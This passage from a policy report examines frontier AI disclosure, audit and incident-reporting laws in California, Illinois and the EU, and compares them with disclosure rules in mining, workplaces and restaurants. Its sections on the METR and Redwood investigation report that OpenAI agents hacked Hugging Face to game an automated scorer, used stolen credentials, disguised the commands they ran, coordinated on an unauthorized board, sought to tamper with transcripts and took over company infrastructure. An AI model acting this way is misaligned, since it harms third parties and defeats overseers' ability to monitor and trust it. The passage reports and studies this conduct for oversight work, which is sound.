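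OpenAI's behaviour in February is weak evidence about deterrence. The company cared enough about the wording to explain it in public, but doing so took little effort, and it went ahead with the release. The court orders that Bonta is seeking could be a much greater burden, since they would force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If those requirements slowed every training run, the company would notice them more than a penalty it could pay with half an hour's revenue.

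## Checking whether disclosures are true

An outsider who doubts a developer's safety claims can check whether a required document exists, whether the developer does what it promised in that document, and whether its claims about a model are correct. These checks need very different kinds of access, and a developer can pass one and fail another.

| Check | What the checker needs | What could still be wrong |
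|---|---|---|
| Existence: has the company published or filed the document, and does it cover the required topics? | The company's website, or an agency's files if the document is confidential | The company may ignore its own document |
| Compliance: does the company do what it promised? | Test records, minutes of release decisions, internal logs and interviews with staff | The promises may be weak, or the tests badly designed |
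| Accuracy: are the claims about the model correct? | The model itself, ideally with its safeguards off, plus test questions, settings, raw answers and logs of real use | The model may have a dangerous ability that nobody tested for |

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and then reports that its new model gives no such help. A journalist can confirm within minutes that both documents are online. Someone with access to the test records might find that staff ran the test two days after the release, breaking the promise. Even if they ran it on time, they may have tested a version trained to refuse such questions, which would reveal little about what the model could do for a user who got past the refusals. The company's claim could also be correct by luck if it skipped the test, so a correct claim doesn't prove compliance.

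Outsiders can't always verify a developer's claims about a model, even with full access to it. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so an outsider would have struggled to confirm that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let outsiders examine evidence that companies normally keep private. METR had just urged AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved.

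For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. They read about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). They also had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

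They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the internal research model that made up about 95% of the agents involved, so they couldn't test whether it still misbehaved under different instructions. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers as well.

OpenAI set the period under investigation at 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from the last week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7–13 July. Both periods leave out the warnings in May and the days after 13 July, when agents took control of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

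The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The researchers agreed not to examine:

- whether the breach was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances;
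- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security compromise went;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

These terms let METR check whether claims about the agents' behaviour were accurate, but not whether OpenAI had followed its safety policies. METR also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its contents. In that report, OpenAI says it engaged the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings.

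### What they found and what stayed unknown

In July, The Decoder summarized OpenAI's account as agents breaking into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test. METR found a different main motive. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The motive matters for prevention because a company that thought its agents only wanted the answers might just hide the answers better. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

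The findings also depended on who chose the evidence. On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts, including some they had already seen, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They revised their report substantially as the evidence grew. To test whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of each message's author. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Other auditors could use the same method to check whether a company has left something out.

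The records were not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR also thought it possible but unlikely that agents had altered messages on the board before OpenAI copied them on 20 July.

Three researchers could not read over a thousand transcripts, many millions of words long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, it described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. METR did not notice the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

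OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

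Some commenters on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to calling the work independent. One wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back for more data, and that the result was much better than the company's account alone. METR did reach its own conclusions, which were unflattering to OpenAI, but OpenAI chose the dates, controlled the data and could have invited no one.

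### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, every large developer must retain an outside auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company that first passes $500 million in revenue during 2028 would qualify as large in January 2029, and the audit requirement would apply to it from about the start of April.

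Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. It is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act doesn't mention access to the model itself or interviews with staff, so an auditor may have to argue that these count as necessary materials.

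In its report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. The verification mainly covers compliance, so a company can pass by perfectly following a weak framework.

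The audit covers the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, which could lead an auditor to question a company's test results. But the ban has a good-faith exception, so a company could pass the audit even if its claim about a model was wrong. The audit covers only the part of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. Incident reporting is in a separate part, so the auditor has no express duty to check whether the company reported every critical safety incident to the state. The auditor can check whether the company followed its own procedures for identifying incidents, because the framework must describe those procedures.

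### Registered auditors and credentialed verifiers in California

California has decided who may conduct audits but has not yet decided whether to require them. Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the companion bill became law the same day.

From 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone in California from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to Mondaq. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't evaluate its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years.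 The state can deregister auditors who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General.

SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations," auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they may charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on their findings, and the company they assess must not control their conclusions. The law expressly doesn't require developers to hire one.

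The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed an earlier draft in which a covered audit could also mean assessing a model against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition omits this and focuses on compliance. A credentialed verifier can still assess how dangerous a model is, but only if a developer asks.

Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that brought some of the deadlines forward. Mondaq gives two different dates for the opening of the register.

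| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2027 | California must publish its criteria for credentialed verifiers (the statute allowed until 1 January 2028) |
| 1 May or 1 December 2027 | California's register of auditors must open |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's audit duty begins |
| 1 January 2029 | California bars unregistered auditors from covered audits |

The main legal benefit of a voluntary audit is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, SB 813 as enacted makes the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the jury its audit, but the jury can still find the developer careless. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

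Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a developer, since AB 1405 requires the audit report to list remedies for any deficiencies. A plaintiff who obtained a report listing a weakness the company had not fixed could use it to show that the company knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might advise against a voluntary audit unless the company is ready to fix whatever the auditor finds. Newsom has since proposed requiring independent verification.

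### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. ANI reported both promises in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator inside a company could watch it prepare a release instead of reconstructing events from records weeks later.

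There is little public evidence so far of what either pledge has produced. Newsom's September order also asked officials to study whether California's credentialed verifiers could work on site at frontier companies, with recommendations due by 16 November.

METR's experience shows why the terms of an embedded evaluator's access and publication rights matter more than working inside the company. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to open a dataset or publish a finding could work there for a year and tell the public very little. A pledge also leaves the company free to end the arrangement, perhaps just when the evaluator has found something serious.

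### Who pays, who is competent and what they check against

An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to please the client. Illinois and California both forbid tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, which prevents the most blatant form of this conflict of interest. But the Illinois law lets the developer choose its auditor and doesn't limit how often it can switch, so a company could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

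An auditor that charges no fee can still depend on the developer. METR charged nothing but needed OpenAI's goodwill for access and data. An Illinois auditor will be paid but will have a legal right to the records, which may make it more independent in practice. A state could go further by assigning auditors itself and recovering the cost through the fees it already charges developers.

Competent auditors may be hard to find. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected to a 2025 draft of AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly. Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. The computing for METR's investigation was worth about 0.08% of the $500 million revenue threshold, though salaries would add to that.

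The shortage of qualified auditors is a better objection. Singer, Bateman and colleagues also say that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and California's 12-month rule will keep some of them from auditing their former employers' work. But only a few companies are large frontier developers, so Illinois will need only a few audits a year, and auditors have until 2028 to hire and train staff.

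There is also no settled standard for how safe a frontier model should be. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These can guide how auditors gather evidence, but they don't define an acceptable level of danger. Without such a standard, vague promises are as hard to audit as to enforce. SB 813 may eventually help, because it requires the state to convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing companies to identify standards.

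### Secrets, and models that expect a test

Every outsider who sees a model's weaknesses or a company's research could leak them. Illinois therefore lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to work on site. Those limits are reasonable for a short document but could prevent an effective audit of agents' behaviour. METR could analyse its transcripts quickly only because OpenAI raised the processing limit for the team's AI tools to 400 million tokens a minute. A better compromise is to let auditors run the model and their analysis on the company's computers, so they can test the model thoroughly without taking anything away.

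Better access won't help much if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. An auditor could then report the results accurately and still mislead the public about how the model behaves in ordinary use. The Hugging Face agents show how this could happen. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts, and at least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, but tampered transcripts could also deceive a human auditor who relied on them.

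METR caught the agents partly because they discussed the tampering openly in their chains of thought. Auditors should therefore ask for the reasoning as well as the actions, and for logs of ordinary use as well as test results. Companies can help by storing logs where agents can't edit them. Future models may learn to hide their reasoning, so auditors can't rely on this evidence indefinitely. Some LessWrong readers suggested analysing the records with a model from another company, which would be safer because a model may be lenient toward agents that reason as it does.

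## Confidentiality and what authorities do with the reports

An independent auditor may be able to read a developer's internal records, but everyone else depends on what the company publishes and what officials pass on. The state laws and the EU's AI Act let both companies and officials withhold a lot. Some of this secrecy keeps dangerous information away from attackers, and some of it makes it hard to tell whether companies are reporting at all.

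### What a company may cut from a published document

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as the developer can without revealing the secret, and the developer must keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which copies most of California's wording, also requires developers to justify their redactions and keep the missing text.

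The developer decides which redactions are necessary, and no official has to approve them. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express right to see the full text. The Attorney General could subpoena it during an investigation, though he says OpenAI gave him little when he tried this. In Illinois, auditors will be entitled to unredacted versions.

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "A model crosses our biological threshold if it helps a graduate student complete 8 of these 12 steps", followed by a list of the steps. The company could cut the list and explain that publishing the steps would help an attacker. Readers would still know that a threshold exists and roughly how strict it is. If the company cut the whole sentence, nobody outside could tell later whether it had broken its promise, and the Attorney General would have to learn that the promise existed before trying to enforce it.

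The EU's Code of Practice handles a model's parameter count well, giving most recipients only a range. When OpenAI cut material from METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, METR had seen the full version and could vouch for most of the cuts. When a company redacts its own framework, readers have no such assurance unless an auditor has checked the redactions.

### Documents the public cannot request

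California's Public Records Act lets people request documents from state agencies. The statute, as published on CounselStack, exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from protected employees from that act. An exemption generally lets an agency refuse a request but does not by itself prohibit the agency from publishing the documents.

Cal OES must protect the internal-use summaries more strictly than the incident reports by limiting access to staff with a specific need to know. Late amendments to the bill removed assessments of internal-use risk from the public documents and made the summaries confidential, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

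The table shows who can see each kind of document in California.

| Document | The public | The governor and legislature | The federal government and other state agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and transparency report | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Incident report | No, apart from an anonymized annual summary | If Cal OES or the Attorney General sends it | If Cal OES or the Attorney General sends it |
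| Summary of internal-use risk | No | The Act provides no express route | The Act provides no express route |

Before passing on an incident report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Even lawmakers may therefore receive a version that omits information the company calls a trade secret, as CalMatters noted when the law took effect.

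The restrictions on internal-use summaries are harder to justify. These summaries may contain the state's earliest evidence about models more capable than any on sale, yet the Act leaves them out of both the annual summary and the list of documents officials may send to the legislature. If three companies told Cal OES in the same quarter that their internal models had begun to evade monitoring, but no event met the definition of a critical safety incident, lawmakers might never hear about it.

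### Which secrets need to be kept

Trade secrets are the most common reason for redaction, but they usually justify withholding only details, such as a training method that a competitor could copy. A statement that a model failed a safety test gives a competitor little to copy. Unreleased models are an exception, because rivals may benefit from knowing that one exists and what it can do. A state could still publish the number of companies that reported a serious internal risk, without naming them.

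Security sometimes requires hiding even the existence of a problem for a short time, because attackers who learn that a widely used program has an unknown flaw can look for it before anyone has fixed it. Once the fix is available, there is little reason left for secrecy. A company can often disclose an attack early and leave the technical account for later. Hugging Face, for example, announced the break-in to its systems within days, without waiting to find out which model was responsible.

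Some technical details stay dangerous for much longer. If a user found a prompt that made a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, officials should not publish the prompt or the answer. They could disclose that the model's safeguards had failed and that the company had fixed them.

Of these reasons, only the need for candour can justify keeping a whole report from the public indefinitely. Staff may write less about their mistakes if they expect journalists and opposing lawyers to read the report, which is why aviation has confidential reporting. The argument is strong for near misses, which outsiders may never discover unless the company discloses them. It is weaker for an attack on another organization, because the victim has an interest in knowing what happened and may disclose the attack anyway.

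None of these reasons prevents Cal OES from publishing the number of reports it has received. Even in a year with only one report, people could usually guess which company had filed it only if the incident was already public.

### Sharing reports between governments

California allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to send incident reports to the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". That phrase most naturally means California's own agencies, so it is unclear whether it covers New York's new office. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that New York's final act adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so officials in the two states could easily compare their reports if they were allowed to exchange them.

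The list omits other AI companies, although they may need a warning most. If one developer reported that its model had escaped through a flaw in widely used software, its competitors might be running it too. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should have the power to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

They also find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments. They think the federal government will often have to lead when a model threatens national security, because states may lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. An assessment that stays in a state office could then not reach the people who can respond. The developer's concern about leaks is reasonable, since each extra recipient is another place the information could be stolen from. A state could reduce that risk by sending federal officials only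 the assessments that raise a serious concern.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if those regulators have agreed to protect it adequately.

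Arnold and Llerena see this as an opportunity for the United States, because the AI Office may learn facts about American companies that American officials don't have. The Code calls for an incident's root cause and California doesn't, so California officials could learn more about an incident in their own state from the AI Office than from the company. Sharing this information would first require a confidentiality agreement, and it is unclear whether a state agency could enter into one without the federal government.

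### What happens to a report at Cal OES

Companies had no official system for reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, advised them to use the contact details on the agency's website in the meantime. Cal OES has since opened a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also use the portal.

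The Act does not specify which staff read the reports or what expertise they need. The portal is on the page of the state's cybersecurity centre. Jonathan Snow, who answered lawmakers' questions in August, is a deputy director for the agency's Homeland Security Division. At least one frontier AI policy researcher, Michael Chen, has joined the agency.

Suppose a developer discovers that a model altered its own activity logs during routine programming work, and decides this counts as a critical safety incident. The developer fills in the four items on the state's form and might describe the event in two sentences: "The model changed log entries to hide that it had used the internet. We have blocked its access."

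Cal OES must review this report. A capable reviewer would want to know how long the model had been doing it, whether other models had done the same, and how the company found out. The Act lets the agency ask these questions but doesn't require the company to answer them. It also gives Cal OES no power to inspect the company's systems, question its staff or stop it from using the model. The agency can pass the report to the Attorney General, who can investigate and sue.

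From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and the legislature an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report can include incidents reported by the public if the agency chose to review them. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

Combining the information could remove the details lawmakers most need. If one company was responsible for all three incidents that Cal OES reviewed in a year, a summary that gave only totals would hide that pattern, and lawmakers might blame the whole industry for one company's weak controls. Cal OES could avoid this without naming the company by reporting how many developers were involved and describing the causes in general terms, but the reporting form has no question about causes.

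A summary with no incidents would be even harder to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious had happened, that serious events had fallen outside the definition, or that companies had failed to notice or report them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan already faced this problem at the August hearing, where she called it "unclear" whether anyone was complying. Mission Local reports that she also called it "no secret" that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies met its thresholds for an incident report. Legislators therefore had reason to expect few reports at first, but they had no figures to check this against. No official count seems to have come out since then.

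The internal-use summaries are a better test of compliance, because large developers must file them regularly even if nothing has gone wrong. Cal OES could publish how many developers had filed a summary or arranged a different schedule, without revealing any summary's contents.

### The AI Office's requests for information

Unlike Cal OES, the AI Office has been able to require answers from the companies it supervises since August 2026. In May of that year, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that officials depended on companies to offer access to their models. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but after four or five meetings Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos, a model Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested.

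The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and distinguishes two sets of requests:

- One went to developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release.
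- The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. It asked for those summaries and for an account of how the companies follow EU copyright rules.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports separate requests about copyright. Most of the companies involved received these, but they are little evidence of how the Commission supervises catastrophic risk.

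Mätzler writes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. For some AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but Mondaq describes the requests to providers of general-purpose models as legally binding, with fines for those that ignore them. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can use its stronger powers, such as evaluating the model itself.

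On 11 October, the news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, but had not named them. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported three days later that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's break-ins after the AI Office found their voluntary documents insufficient. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August safety requests covered the same topics, so these may be the same requests rather than a second round.

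The AI Office has also reduced its dependence on what providers choose to tell it. It has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. It can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. By late November, the Office had not publicly announced any penalty resulting from these measures.

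### Deciding which reports are urgent

If California widens its reporting duty as Governor Newsom has proposed, Cal OES will need a way to sort reports by urgency. Singer, Bateman and colleagues treat this triage as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. If the agency has few staff, each additional kind of reportable event leaves less time for the others.

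*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes a more specific test for events that have not yet caused harm. Raising the alarm would be justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely unless someone acts, and nobody can see both the source of the danger and its results.

The theft of a frontier model's weights could meet all three conditions. Copies can spread within hours, nobody can recall them, and the developer can't see what the thieves do with them. A model giving a customer detailed help with a biological weapon could also meet them. The developer can read the conversation but can't see whether the customer has bought equipment. The police might notice the purchases without knowing about the conversation.

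The Hugging Face breach would probably not have met the test, because irreversible harm on a large scale seemed unlikely. It did meet the other conditions: OpenAI and Hugging Face each knew only part of what was happening, and time was short while the agents were active. Arnold and Llerena similarly think that events like it may allow a more relaxed deadline. Yet outsiders learned more from it about how agents can get out of control than from any other incident that year. A triage system designed only for emergencies would give such a report low priority, so an agency also needs time for slower study of events that reveal something new.

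Officials may also spend years deciding what to collect. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). California avoided that delay by putting its definition in the statute, but the definition was too narrow for the summer's incidents, and Cal OES can't widen it.

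### Are reports useful to a weak agency?

Arnold and Llerena argue that if reports stay with a state agency that has limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting "without most of the benefit". Cal OES fits this description fairly well.

Reports could in principle lead to better laws even if the agency does nothing else with them, but there is little evidence of this so far. In September, Newsom told agencies to recommend ways of extending reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. But he was responding to break-ins that had come to light outside the state's reporting system. The annual summary may do more to improve laws, but lawmakers would learn more from a detailed account of one incident than from a table of anonymous totals.

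Early reports help officials respond to emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits California's 24-hour rule with enabling a rapid response. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) also treats current information about frontier models as necessary for responding effectively to their risks. The California Report argued that incident reporting "does not necessarily require AI-specific regulatory authority or tools", according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

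This reply is stronger when the danger is outside the company. If a model has helped someone make a pathogen, police can investigate that person and health officials can alert hospitals, and neither needs power over AI companies. These ordinary powers help much less if the danger is an agent running on a company's own servers, because the company may be the only one able to stop it quickly.

Under California's November recommendations, officials could order a model halted if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The recommendations also call for independent verifiers to give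 state regulators their unredacted findings. These measures would require new legislation.

Giving agencies more authority would achieve little without staff able to use it. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California Report, told CalMatters that SB 53's effectiveness depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about a proposed federal framework that would require a government evaluation before release. If the evaluators missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a short-staffed agency would do little to constrain developers. Outside experts could help. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes giving independent specialists key information so that they can advise officials, which confidentiality rules would have to allow.

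The power to require answers to follow-up questions may matter more for most reports than the power to shut down a model. The AI Office judged the documents it had from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and could require more. Cal OES, with the same documents, could only have requested more. California's recommendations would have Cal OES investigate after every emergency shutdown, but such shutdowns should be extremely rare. A duty to answer the agency's questions after any reported incident would burden companies less than a shutdown and would let officials learn from incidents before a shutdown was needed.

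## What mandated disclosure did in other industries

The frontier AI laws are too recent for anyone to measure whether they make companies safer. Governments have required disclosure in other industries for decades, and economists have studied some of those rules with methods that can separate the effect of disclosure from other changes at the time. Some rules led to fewer injuries, but at least one led to worse medical care.

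Scholars disagree about how well mandated disclosure has worked. In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue for "targeted transparency", which gives people simple, relevant facts when they make a decision. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identifies the hygiene grade in a restaurant window as their model case. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called disclosure a "spectacular failure", arguing that ordinary people meet far more disclosures than they could ever read and often can't use the ones they do read. Most of their examples are consumer documents, such as loan terms and privacy notices. A long system card looks more like a loan agreement than a restaurant grade, but its main readers are specialists, so the sceptics' argument applies to it less.

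### Publicity about mines and workplaces

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to include their serious safety violations in those reports. They also had four business days to announce any order that inspectors issued because of an imminent danger. This information was already public on a government website, which had listed inspections, violations and injuries since 2000, but few people visited it, and anyone who wanted a company's full record had to add up the records of its mines one by one.

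*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of the 151 companies under the rule with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Relative to the other mines, violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Labour productivity in coal mines also fell, at a cost of about 0.9% of revenue, which suggests the companies changed how they worked. When a company announced an imminent-danger order, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings.

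The main doubt is whether disclosure or the disaster caused the change, since public anger about Upper Big Branch may have affected listed companies most. Christensen and colleagues checked this against a 2006 mining law, which also followed fatal accidents but covered every mine. The two groups of mines responded similarly to that law, which makes disclosure the more likely cause. However, the accidents behind the 2006 law killed 14 workers and may have caused less anger.

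Publicity about one company can also change what other companies do. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, standardized its rule for press releases. When an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions, OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. It did not publicize the cutoff. Workplaces fined $41,000 are much like those fined $39,000, so the rule assigned publicity almost at random among violators close to the cutoff.

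*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) used this unintended feature of the design to study workplaces near the violators. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Those workplaces also had fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents. Employers had little reason to expect an inspection, since OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces in a year.

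Johnson's draft estimated that OSHA would need at least 40 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In the published version, Johnson (2020) put the figure at 210. Slides by Johnson (2022) show effects up to 50 kilometres away, which may explain part of the increase, but a revision this large is a reason to treat both numbers as rough. The method measures effects only near the cutoff, so it can't show how employers would react to news of a much worse violation.

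In both cases, government inspectors had found the violations. The companies did not assess themselves.

### Two famous successes with weak comparison groups

Under a 1986 law, manufacturers assess and report how much of each listed chemical each factory releases, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Releases fell by 46% from 1988 to 1999 while the economy grew rapidly, according to Brookings' *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?*. By 1997, the EPA was calling the inventory one of its most effective environmental requirements.

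*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied the first release of data from the US Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989. It found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures, and that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

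This fits the theory that investors punished polluters and managers responded. But a company that had just had an unusually dirty year would probably have improved anyway. A more serious problem is that every covered factory began reporting at the same time, leaving no similar factories outside the inventory for comparison. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which would have reduced some of the same emissions. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui treats the inventory's effect as a common belief that still needs testing, and examines it at oil refineries.

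Later studies made better comparisons. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) found that, among 25,523 plants, those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions and emitted less. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang) examined a separate 2010 rule that required large facilities to report greenhouse gas emissions. Power plants under the rule cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7% relative to plants outside it.

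Restaurant grades have had a more troubled history. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Within two months, the county was giving restaurants a letter grade after each inspection, and many had to post the grade in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie found that grading raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, and that restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted grading, and officials often cited the fall in illness as a reason.

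Ho and colleagues accepted that finding until they tried to design a grading system for Seattle. They then collected many more years of data and found that one of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit the south of the state before grading began, so admissions there were due to fall anyway. They also applied the original method to southern counties that had never changed their grading and found the same "effect".

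The method compares changes in Los Angeles with changes elsewhere, and foodborne illness with other digestive illness, which grades should not affect:

effect = (foodborne change in Los Angeles − foodborne change elsewhere) − (other digestive change in Los Angeles − other digestive change elsewhere)

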